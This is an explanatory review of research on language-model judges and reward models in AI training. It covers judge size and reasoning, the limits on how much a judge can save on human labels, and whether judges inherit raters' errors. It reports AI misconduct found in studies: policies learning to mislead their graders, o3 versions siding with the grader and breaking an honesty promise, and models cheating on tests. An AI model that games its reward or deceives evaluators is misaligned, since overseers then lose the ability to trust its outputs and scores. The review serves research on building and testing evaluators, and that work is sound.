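Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up with the top score of 9 from those judges. Their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then collapsed, whatever the size of the training judge. Larger judges generally delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, as larger reward models had in 2022. The researchers also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and none prevented the reward hacking.

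By contrast, when policies were trained with the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from the reference judge rose until the end of training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the usual standard of such experiments, the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. They looked most closely at the Llama policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter judge, and all 100 outputs they inspected from it used the same strategy. The reference judge's instructions already warned it about answers written to get a high score. The researchers rewrote those instructions several times with this strategy in mind, but the judge still gave the outputs high marks.

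The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%. This was above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

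The strategy may have carried over because the judges share mistakes. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same company, so a judge from another developer might have resisted it better, though the experiment doesn't test that. The experiment shows that a weak policy can fool judges far more capable than itself, and that a second judge doesn't always catch it.

### Similar agreement, different policies

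A judge's agreement with the reference judge on the test set was a poor guide to what happened in training. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100:

| Training judge | How it learned | Agreement with reference judge | Policies' final score from reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | Scores only | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Scores only | 89.7 | Low |
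| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | High |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |

The non-reasoning judge with rubrics, which the reference judge had written for each prompt, had the highest agreement with the reference judge. Training on its verdicts still led to reward hacking that the reference judge could detect. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge less often, yet policies trained on its verdicts ended with high scores. Agreement is averaged over ordinary answers, but training moves a policy towards very unusual ones.

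Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the reference judge's reasoning, led to the same kind of reward hacking as the non-reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of the reasoning process can be critical. A less encouraging explanation is that imitating the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, made the small judges closer copies of it, including its weaknesses. A policy that learns to exploit a close copy will probably also score well with the original, whereas one that exploits a quirk of some other judge will score poorly. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the second accounts for the misleading outputs as well as the high scores.

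The amount of reasoning mattered too. The researchers trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written at different effort settings:

| Reasoning effort | Agreement with reference judge | Average length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.9 | 43 tokens |
| Medium | 86.0 | 200 tokens |
| High | 89.3 | 982 tokens |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training rewards fastest and had the worst reward hacking. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were worse than those trained with the high-effort judge. The low-effort judge had fewer training examples (125,000), so effort may not explain the entire gap. Using an ordinary Qwen3 4B with thinking mode on as the judge, not trained on the reference judge's verdicts, improved the policies very little.

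This study's results may not generalise far. It has one reference judge and no human ratings, so nobody knows how good the policies were at any point, including during the slow rise before the jump. The policies were small. The effect was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, and the policies that started from the two Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reduced the reward hacking but didn't stop it. A frontier model might behave differently as either policy or judge.

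In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a milder mismatch between accuracy and usefulness. Their judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false marks in all four settings, but training on ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties, and the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same score.

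They also varied whether the judge wrote its critique before or after the verdict. Writing it afterwards gave the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the advantage was clearest with a 3-billion-parameter judge. They suggest that a weak judge writes a faulty critique and then follows it in its verdict. Most of the differences are small, and gpt-oss-120b did the grading here too. Still, a short explanation before the verdict evidently does not give the same benefit as the long reasoning in Liu and colleagues' best judges.

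### When a stronger judge helps

Stronger judges do lead to better policies in some experiments, at least for a while. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same criteria. The researchers looked at the criteria a policy had newly satisfied according to its judge, and counted how many all three panel members rejected:

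| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293, then a decline | 0.316, at the last checkpoint |

The stronger judge was better on every measure, and HealthBench, which was not used in training, independently supports this. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but they were of nearly the same kinds. A typical mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge in the same way as the smaller policy.

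gpt-oss-120b held up as a judge here, although policies learned to fool it in the study by Liu and colleagues. A judge that checks one specific criterion at a time may be harder to game than one that gives an overall score. The runs may also have been too short for policies to learn to fool it. The HealthBench results run only to around step 450, and the sharp rise in Liu and colleagues' study came only after step 700, although the set-ups differ too much to compare steps directly.

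Even training with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, didn't make the answers better overall. On the medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric points rewarded an answer for including something, and few penalised false or irrelevant material. A better judge can apply such a rubric more faithfully, but it can't supply the missing criteria. The stronger judge still helped, since overall quality dropped less than half as much as with GPT-4o-mini. The reference is again a panel of models, and each configuration had only one training run.

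People rated the results of two experiments, and both sets of ratings were positive. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined three training signals: a rubric that GPT-5 wrote for each prompt in advance, an overall score from a Qwen3.5 judge with 35 billion parameters, and small programs that checked exact requirements such as length. In a small blind comparison, people preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of cases and the original model's in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. Language models making the same comparison preferred the trained model's answer in 56.7% to 62.0% of cases, somewhat more often than people did.

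The raters weren't experts, and the researchers describe the comparison as a diagnostic check. IFBench gives firmer support because it tests precise instructions that programs can grade, so a policy can't raise its score by misleading a judge. Qwen3 4B rose from 29.4% to 35.9% on it, though part of the gain may come from the programs in the reward, which checked similar requirements.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, December 2025) has the most careful human evaluation. The policy, Qwen3 30B, was trained to write a research plan for a given goal. A language model extracted the goals and grading criteria from published papers, and a frozen copy of the policy judged each plan against the criteria. Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans. They preferred the trained policy's plan for 70% of goals, and the average score they gave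 rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

In this case the judge was exactly as capable as the policy at the start, but it could see the criteria, which came from people who had already solved the problem, and the policy could not. Judges in *No Free Labels* gained similarly from seeing a human reference answer. The researchers also had to impose a strict length limit, because early policies collected more points by writing longer and longer plans. The experts rated the plans without anyone carrying them out, so a plan that merely looked convincing could have won.

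None of these experiments with human ratings varied the judge's size or reasoning. Lee and colleagues did vary size in 2024, but it made little difference to which policy people preferred. So there is good evidence that AI feedback can improve answers in people's judgment, and that larger judges and reasoning judges raise the scores that other models give the trained policy. It is still unknown whether people prefer a policy trained with a reasoning judge.

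### Policies that side with the grader

All the policies described so far could have found their judge's errors by trial and error. A policy that can predict what its grader rewards could target those errors directly, without waiting for a rare feature to turn up by chance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to pursue what the grader rewards.

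This is hard to measure, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. The researchers separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. They chose styles with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which the two copies use a style, where the first believes that the grader wants it and the second that users do, the measure is

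gap = ln(*r*₁ / (1 − *r*₁)) − ln(*r*₂ / (1 − *r*₂))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers first trained models to please a particular party, and the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, both against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead put users in conflict with leadership, the gap changed comparatively little, so the trend seems specific to the grader.

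In a test with more at stake than code style, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completed tasks and leadership prefers honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. On the scale above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so most of its gap comes from the drop to 9%. Its honesty depended largely on whether it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

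The effect was similar in an existing version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests during training. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The study covers only coding tasks, the strength of the trend varies between tests, and o3 dates from 2025. The grader in the documents is an automated code grader, so the results show how policies change in training but provide little evidence about language models as judges. Safety training, which these versions of o3 did not have, might also weaken the tendency.

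If the tendency carries over to AI feedback, a better judge would only partly solve the problem. A more accurate judge's rewards differ less often from what the developer wants, so a policy does less harm by following them. But with fewer differences, it is also harder to tell whether the policy is doing what the developer wants or seeking the judge's approval, and training can't penalise it for seeking approval when the judge is right.

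## Theoretical limits and the argument that judges inherit errors

A developer who can't fully trust a judge's scores can have people label a sample of the answers and use those labels to correct for the judge's errors. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the developer still needs at least half as many human labels as without a judge.

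### How much a corrected judge can save

The developer wants to know a model's true score, the share of its answers that are right. "Right" can mean correct, better than a rival model's answer, or safe. True marks are expensive compared with the judge's marks, which cost almost nothing.

The standard correction is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge marks a very large number of answers and passes 80% of them. People then mark a random 1,000 of these answers and pass 90%, while the judge passed 80% of the same 1,000. The judge appears to be 10 points too strict, so the developer adds 10 points and reports a score of 90%. This method gives the right result on average even if the judge is very inaccurate, but the result is only as precise as the estimate of the correction.

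When a developer uses a judge to score a model, the human labels are used to estimate the judge's error rate instead of the model's. If the judge is wrong at least as often as the model, its error rate is no easier to estimate, and the corrected score is no more precise than a plain average of the 1,000 human labels. Averaging these two estimates can still help. At best, their errors are almost independent, and averaging them halves the variance, as doubling the number of labels would. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method does better than the best weighted average of the two estimates, provided that the labels come from a random sample and the method makes no assumptions about how the judge errs.

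More exactly, if ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks, the share of human labels that the developer still needs is at least

1 − ρ²

When the judge's agreement with the true marks is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score, ρ² can't exceed 0.5.

The saving can be much smaller than half. Suppose a model gets 900 of every 1,000 answers right, and the developer would need 1,000 human labels without a judge. With unlimited marks from the judge, the formula gives:

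| Judge | Wrong answers it fails (of 100) | Right answers it fails (of 900) | Agreement | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Errs equally in both directions | 50 | 50 | 90% | 802 |
| Errs only by being too strict | 100 | 100 | 90% | 556 |
| Makes half as many mistakes as the model | 75 | 25 | 95% | 478 |
| Makes a tenth as many | 95 | 5 | 99% | 108 |

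Three of these judges have the same 90% agreement, but one saves no labels and another saves 444. The judge that wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails has a pass rate of exactly 90%, so its raw score is correct, but the developer can't know that without labels.

The last two rows show that the bound is higher when the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, using it can make the labels as useful as up to 2/ε times as many labels. The bound is therefore a factor of 4 for the judge with half as many mistakes and 20 for the judge with a tenth as many, but they achieve only about 2 and 9.

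Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on real models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, an exam-style knowledge test, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it never reached two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor somewhat. It then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which is about 5 points less accurate than the judge.

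### Why the limit matters most for new models

A developer who has just trained the best model available has no better model to judge it. An older judge is probably less accurate, and if the new model judges itself, the judge is only about as accurate as the model it evaluates and makes the same mistakes. Current judges may greatly reduce the number of labels needed to evaluate an old model such as GPT-4o, but they will save much less on models of their own generation, at least on questions where judging is about as hard as answering. Making judges larger doesn't remove this limit if the models they evaluate improve at the same rate.

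Without correction, a judge's errors can make the better model score lower. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model X gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the models are graded against the judge's answers, X scores 95 because it also matches the judge on the 15 questions they both get wrong, while Y matches it on only 5 such questions and scores 85. Dorner and colleagues proved that on two-option questions, the better model always scores lower when both models know everything the judge knows and more. Under that condition, correcting the judge's scores saves at most a ninth of the labels that would otherwise be needed.

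The effect is still visible in real models, though they differ less neatly. Using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models on MMLU badly scrambled their ranking, even though 79% of those answers were correct. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its errors at random, kept the ranking almost intact.

The bound is especially restrictive for rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000, a judge that errs on even one answer in 1,000 can at best halve the number of human labels needed. A developer can avoid this limit by having people review mainly the answers that the judge flags, since the theorem applies only to random samples. This finds harmful answers faster, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed. Another option is to assume limits on the judge's true and false positive rates in advance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly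 Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate, which helps only if the assumed limits also hold for the new model.

### The inheritance argument

The theorem assumes that somebody can supply true labels. A more worrying argument starts from the possibility that the best available labels are themselves wrong in a regular way:

1. A judge learns what counts as a good answer from human labels, from a written specification or from other models' verdicts.
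2. All of these sources contain some systematic errors.
3. Training rewards the judge for matching its source, so it learns any error that follows a pattern along with everything else.
4. A more capable judge can learn the pattern more exactly. Size and reasoning therefore fix mistakes that come from a lack of ability, but they can't fix a wrong target.

Suppose hurried raters compare 100 pairs of answers to sums like the one about the jacket. They choose the right answer in 80 pairs, and in the other 20 they choose the wrong one because it includes the line "I have double-checked this result". A judge that does the arithmetic perfectly agrees with the raters on 80 pairs, while one that predicts the raters' choices, including their mistakes, agrees on all 100. Training on these labels favours the second judge, and so does any test that uses the same raters' labels.

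*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) contains the best-known version of this worry. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan. The developers add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on cases that people can judge easily.

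The developers hope to train what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, a reporter that passes on what the system has inferred about the room. They may instead get a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers wherever people judge correctly. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Any human mistake in the training labels favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces that mistake.

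Better labels don't solve this problem, because a reporter trained on labels from people with AI assistants can learn to simulate such a person, and it will still miss whatever that person would miss. The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, later considered rewarding reporters whose answers depend more closely on the system's internal state. Its *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could get around this by using the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible.

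Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case and reject a training method once they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Their argument shows that fitting human labels doesn't guarantee an honest reporter. They don't estimate how often training produces a human simulator, and they were optimistic about finding a solution.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) apply similar reasoning to ordinary chatbot training. They argue that people can't evaluate hard tasks well and that a model can mislead them. They call both problems fundamental, meaning that a full solution would require something other than human feedback. In one study they cite, people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Different raters can also make the same mistakes,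 so adding raters doesn't reliably cancel those mistakes out. The same is often true of adding judges.

Casper and colleagues doubt that AI feedback avoids these problems. Judges learn from text that people wrote, and people also write the judges' prompts. Somebody has to make sure that a judge has learned what the developer wants before the judge can teach it to another model.

### Evidence that judges learn raters' mistakes

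There is good evidence that judges pick up patterns in preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how reward models and language-model judges respond to features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. The researchers traced such preferences to differences between the preferred and rejected answers in the data used to train reward models.

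However, these models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, so they seem to have turned mild tendencies in the data into crude rules. A more capable judge might learn more precisely when people like structure and when they don't, but matching the raters more closely is an improvement only where the raters are right.

The tendency to agree with the user is a better example of an error that starts with people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies of this and similar biases. One found that agreement with the user's existing beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and that a model trained on such preferences favoured flattering answers over truthful ones. Others found that reinforcement learning turned a slight preference for length in the data into a strong one.

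The most widely discussed experiment is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to check each story answer and ten to check each program. Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share of outputs that were correct. People also approved wrong outputs more often, by 24 points for story answers and 18 for programs.

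Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in that paper's set-up. The reward model never received the story, so it had no way to identify the right answer. The policy received such a short piece of the story that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with the full text and a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared.

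Their rerun included no human raters and changed several things at once. When they used the newer model but kept the original cuts to the text, accuracy hardly improved, yet the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't retrain the programming model, and the cuts affected about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive's effect is.

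Even without these faults, the experiment would not cleanly test whether judges inherit human errors. A reward model that isn't given the story will fail however capable it is. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues built the human weakness into the reward themselves. They had noticed that people usually check a program with a couple of easy tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest.

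The claim that more capable judges copy errors more exactly has even less direct support. A good test would train judges of several sizes on labels with a known pattern of mistakes, then compare their verdicts with the correct labels. The studies of preference data didn't do this. Feng and colleagues suspected the opposite in JudgeLRM, where the smaller judge seemed to absorb human biases more readily. Liu and colleagues' results fit the argument better, because their reasoning judges may have learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses by imitating it, but other explanations are possible.

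### Checking can be easier than producing

People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Suppose an item sells for 80 dollars after a 20% discount. A rater who doesn't know how to work out the original price can still take 20% off each proposed answer, and will find that 100 dollars gives the correct sale price while 96 dollars gives 76.80. Casper and colleagues list this advantage as a main reason human feedback works. If raters can check answers reliably, their labels contain few systematic errors for a judge to inherit. The bound on label savings also loosens, because the judge can then be much more accurate than the model it evaluates.

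This reply works where raters have, and use, a reliable check that takes little effort. In JudgeBench, three of the four models that Tan and colleagues tested judged answers about as well as they solved the questions, so the advantage of judging over solving can be small. Training can also erode this advantage, because a policy that gains reward whenever a check misses an error will tend to move toward answers that are hard to check.

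### Strong models and weak supervisors

A capable model might not copy its teacher's errors even when it trains on them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., OpenAI, 2023) tested this by training a strong model on labels from a much weaker one, which stood in for a fallible human supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that a GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level supervisor could recover a substantial part of the performance gap between them. For example, if the supervisor scored 60% and the strong model could reach 90% with true labels, a score of 75% would recover half of the gap.

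Later theory explains how this can happen. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple network that learns from an even simpler one. With plenty of data, the stronger network corrects many of the wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can undo part of the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds that link the strong model's accuracy and calibration to those of its supervisor. The bounds also suggest that the strong model should not be trained for too long.

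How much a student model improves depends on the kind of errors its supervisor makes. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better one if the student filters out more of its errors. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that models gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own.

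This account supports the reply when errors are haphazard and the inheritance argument when they are regular. Many of GPT-2's mistakes probably look close to random to a model like GPT-4. The human tendency to trust a confident tone is much more regular, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing can easily represent it. The 2023 experiment may therefore have tested an easier problem than learning from human raters. A more capable student can also represent more of its supervisor's errors, so extra capability could help or hurt.

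Newer studies give further reasons for caution. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak supervisors still do worse than models trained on true labels, and that confidently wrong labels can derail learning when new cases differ from the training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors and data that share a misleading pattern. It proposes retraining the student on the cases where the student is most confident. This should help when the student is less confident about cases the pattern gets wrong, but a student that has fully learned the pattern will be confident about those too.

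These experiments also rely on true labels to show that the student has improved. For work that people can't grade, a developer would see only that the student disagrees with its supervisor, and would not know which of them is right.

### Writing the standard down

A developer can also state the standard directly instead of learning it from raters' choices, as Bai and colleagues did in Constitutional AI. In the jacket example, a rule such as "give no credit for claims of having checked the answer" would remove the error. On this view, human labels do contain systematic errors, but a judge doesn't have to get its standard from them.

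A written rule corrects only the errors its author knows about. The rule also has to be good, since even a strong judge couldn't make up for the criteria missing from the medical rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues used. Broader principles, such as "prefer the more honest answer", leave fewer gaps, but the judge has to interpret them using meanings it learned from people and other models.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that after one bias in a reward model is corrected, a policy trained to raise its score will turn to other features that the reward model scores highly. It also cites a study in which two methods of removing length bias made reward models less accurate overall. On prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

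*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested when correcting a judge for length helps. The correction improved results on LLMBar, where length has little to do with the right verdict. It made them worse on the news summaries of SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores. Those people may have valued the extra detail or had the same bias as the judge. Either would lead to the same scores, so the scores can't be used to tell which is true.

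## Judging research and other work that is hard to check

The best judges now pick the correct answer to exam-style questions about 96% of the time, but research plans have no answer key. Developers who want AI systems to take over part of AI safety research need judges that can tell a promising experiment from a pointless one, and the only standard is usually the opinion of people who do such research. Developers can't easily do without these people, because a judge no better than the model it evaluates reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

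### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a safety protocol's designers hadn't thought to test. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four reading each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

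Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68%, counting only judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Averaging the partners' first scores did not produce a similar gain.

The benchmark keeps only the confident, revised judgements in which one researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. The team also limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. To estimate human accuracy, they compared each label with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person whose scores determined the label. Those researchers agreed with the label 77% of the time.

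Nineteen models then predicted the labels, most of them at their highest reasoning setting. The team averaged each model's predictions over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the original question. Some of the results:

| Judge | All 92 pairs | Proposals for different questions, questions shown | Proposals for the same question, question shown | Same pairs, question hidden |
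|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |
| Average of all 19 | 52% | 54% | 33% | 47% |

### How much 92 pairs can show

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse 50 proposals. The 19 scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, close to the 5.2 expected if every model guessed independently, and the best of 19 guessing models would typically score around 60%. The ranking is therefore very weak evidence of which models judge better.

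Fable 5 probably has some skill, though. Its 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions is hard to put down to luck, even allowing for the fact that it is the best of 19 models. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers also looks real on the full set, at about 2.5 standard errors. But on the 52 pairs that remain without the four most frequent proposals, the researchers score about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, a gap smaller than its standard error.

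The human figure is also uncertain, ranging from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the limit on repeated proposals removes. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark depends heavily on that person's taste. But the models also scored low on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the label, with Fable 5 at 64% and Kimi K3 at 57%, so doubtful labels don't explain their low scores.

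In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's Astra scored below it. A model that guesses would score 45% or lower about one time in six, so only a score below roughly 40% would be good evidence that a model does worse than guessing. Still, the rerun makes it less likely that the next generation of models will close the gap.

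### What changes a model's score

A model can also score below chance by consistently favouring something the researchers don't value. When the two proposals answered the same question and the prompt included that question, 16 of the 19 models did worse than guessing. They tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the rubric's instructions were to ignore this. Hiding the question raised the average score from 33% to 47%. There are only 18 such pairs, but the comparison is fairly well controlled because the models and proposals were the same in both conditions.

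The models also weigh importance and novelty differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more important. The answers correlated strongly with each model's own overall preference (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' novelty ratings, however, correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) and hardly at all with the models' own overall preferences. *JudgeProfile* found a similar mismatch for chatbot answers.

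That doesn't make the models good judges of novelty in general. Anthropic's system card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in a biology exercise. It overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

Larger models had no visible advantage on TASTE. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, the larger Opus 4.5 scored 54%, and all three versions of GPT-5.6 scored 48%. Haiku's score fell to 40% without the few proposals that appear most often.

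Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, rising from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. When it scored one proposal at a time, it rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats. If 30 of the 92 verdicts changed between low and maximum effort, the standard error of a 12-point gain would be about 6 points, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence.

Prompting changed the scores by similar amounts. Showing Fable 5 the researchers' rubric raised its score from 46% to 60%. Adding examples of the researchers' past judgements to the rubric raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66%, the highest of these results, but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they used the examples to learn which techniques a particular researcher liked. Asking Opus 5 for its own opinion instead of a prediction of a researcher's raised its score from 51% to 62%, slightly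 ahead of Fable 5. With this many prompts and this few pairs, some combination of model and prompt was bound to score well by chance.

### Ten minutes per proposal

One objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had good conditions for judging. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models judged from the proposals and a page or two of instructions, without the discussion that lifted the researchers above chance.

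The team replies that a capable reasoning model should gain more from extra thinking than from a scripted discussion, and that they varied the amount of thinking. This is reasonable, but only Fable 5 clearly used the extra thinking well, and nobody has tried a scripted discussion on these pairs. The team accepts that the result compares models with researchers who have discussed a proposal, which is narrower than claiming that models have worse judgement than researchers.

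More time would probably improve the human labels, but only up to a point. The team used a model to sort 129 disagreements from the discussions by their main cause. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing earlier work, which a slower reading could fix. Another 44% came from different expectations about how a technique would turn out, or from different views of what makes a project worth doing, and more time might not resolve those.

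### Spotting a flawed research plan

Experts should agree more often on whether an experiment can test its hypothesis than on whether it is worth running, because the first question is narrower. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on this narrower question, using 1,099 proposals drawn from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. To create each proposal, a model extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from a paper and left out the results.

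The labels come from the conference reviewers' scores for soundness, not from their overall ratings. The researchers kept only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed, and dropped those with middling scores. That left 641 sound proposals and 458 flawed ones. Each judge wrote a detailed justification before its verdict. A second, stricter prompt told it to call a proposal flawed unless it was clearly strong. The table shows how many of each kind the judges approved:

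| Judge | Flawed, standard prompt | Sound, standard prompt | Flawed, strict prompt | Sound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.4% | 92.5% | 16.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 73.4% | 90.6% | 4.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 10.9% | 35.9% |
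| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
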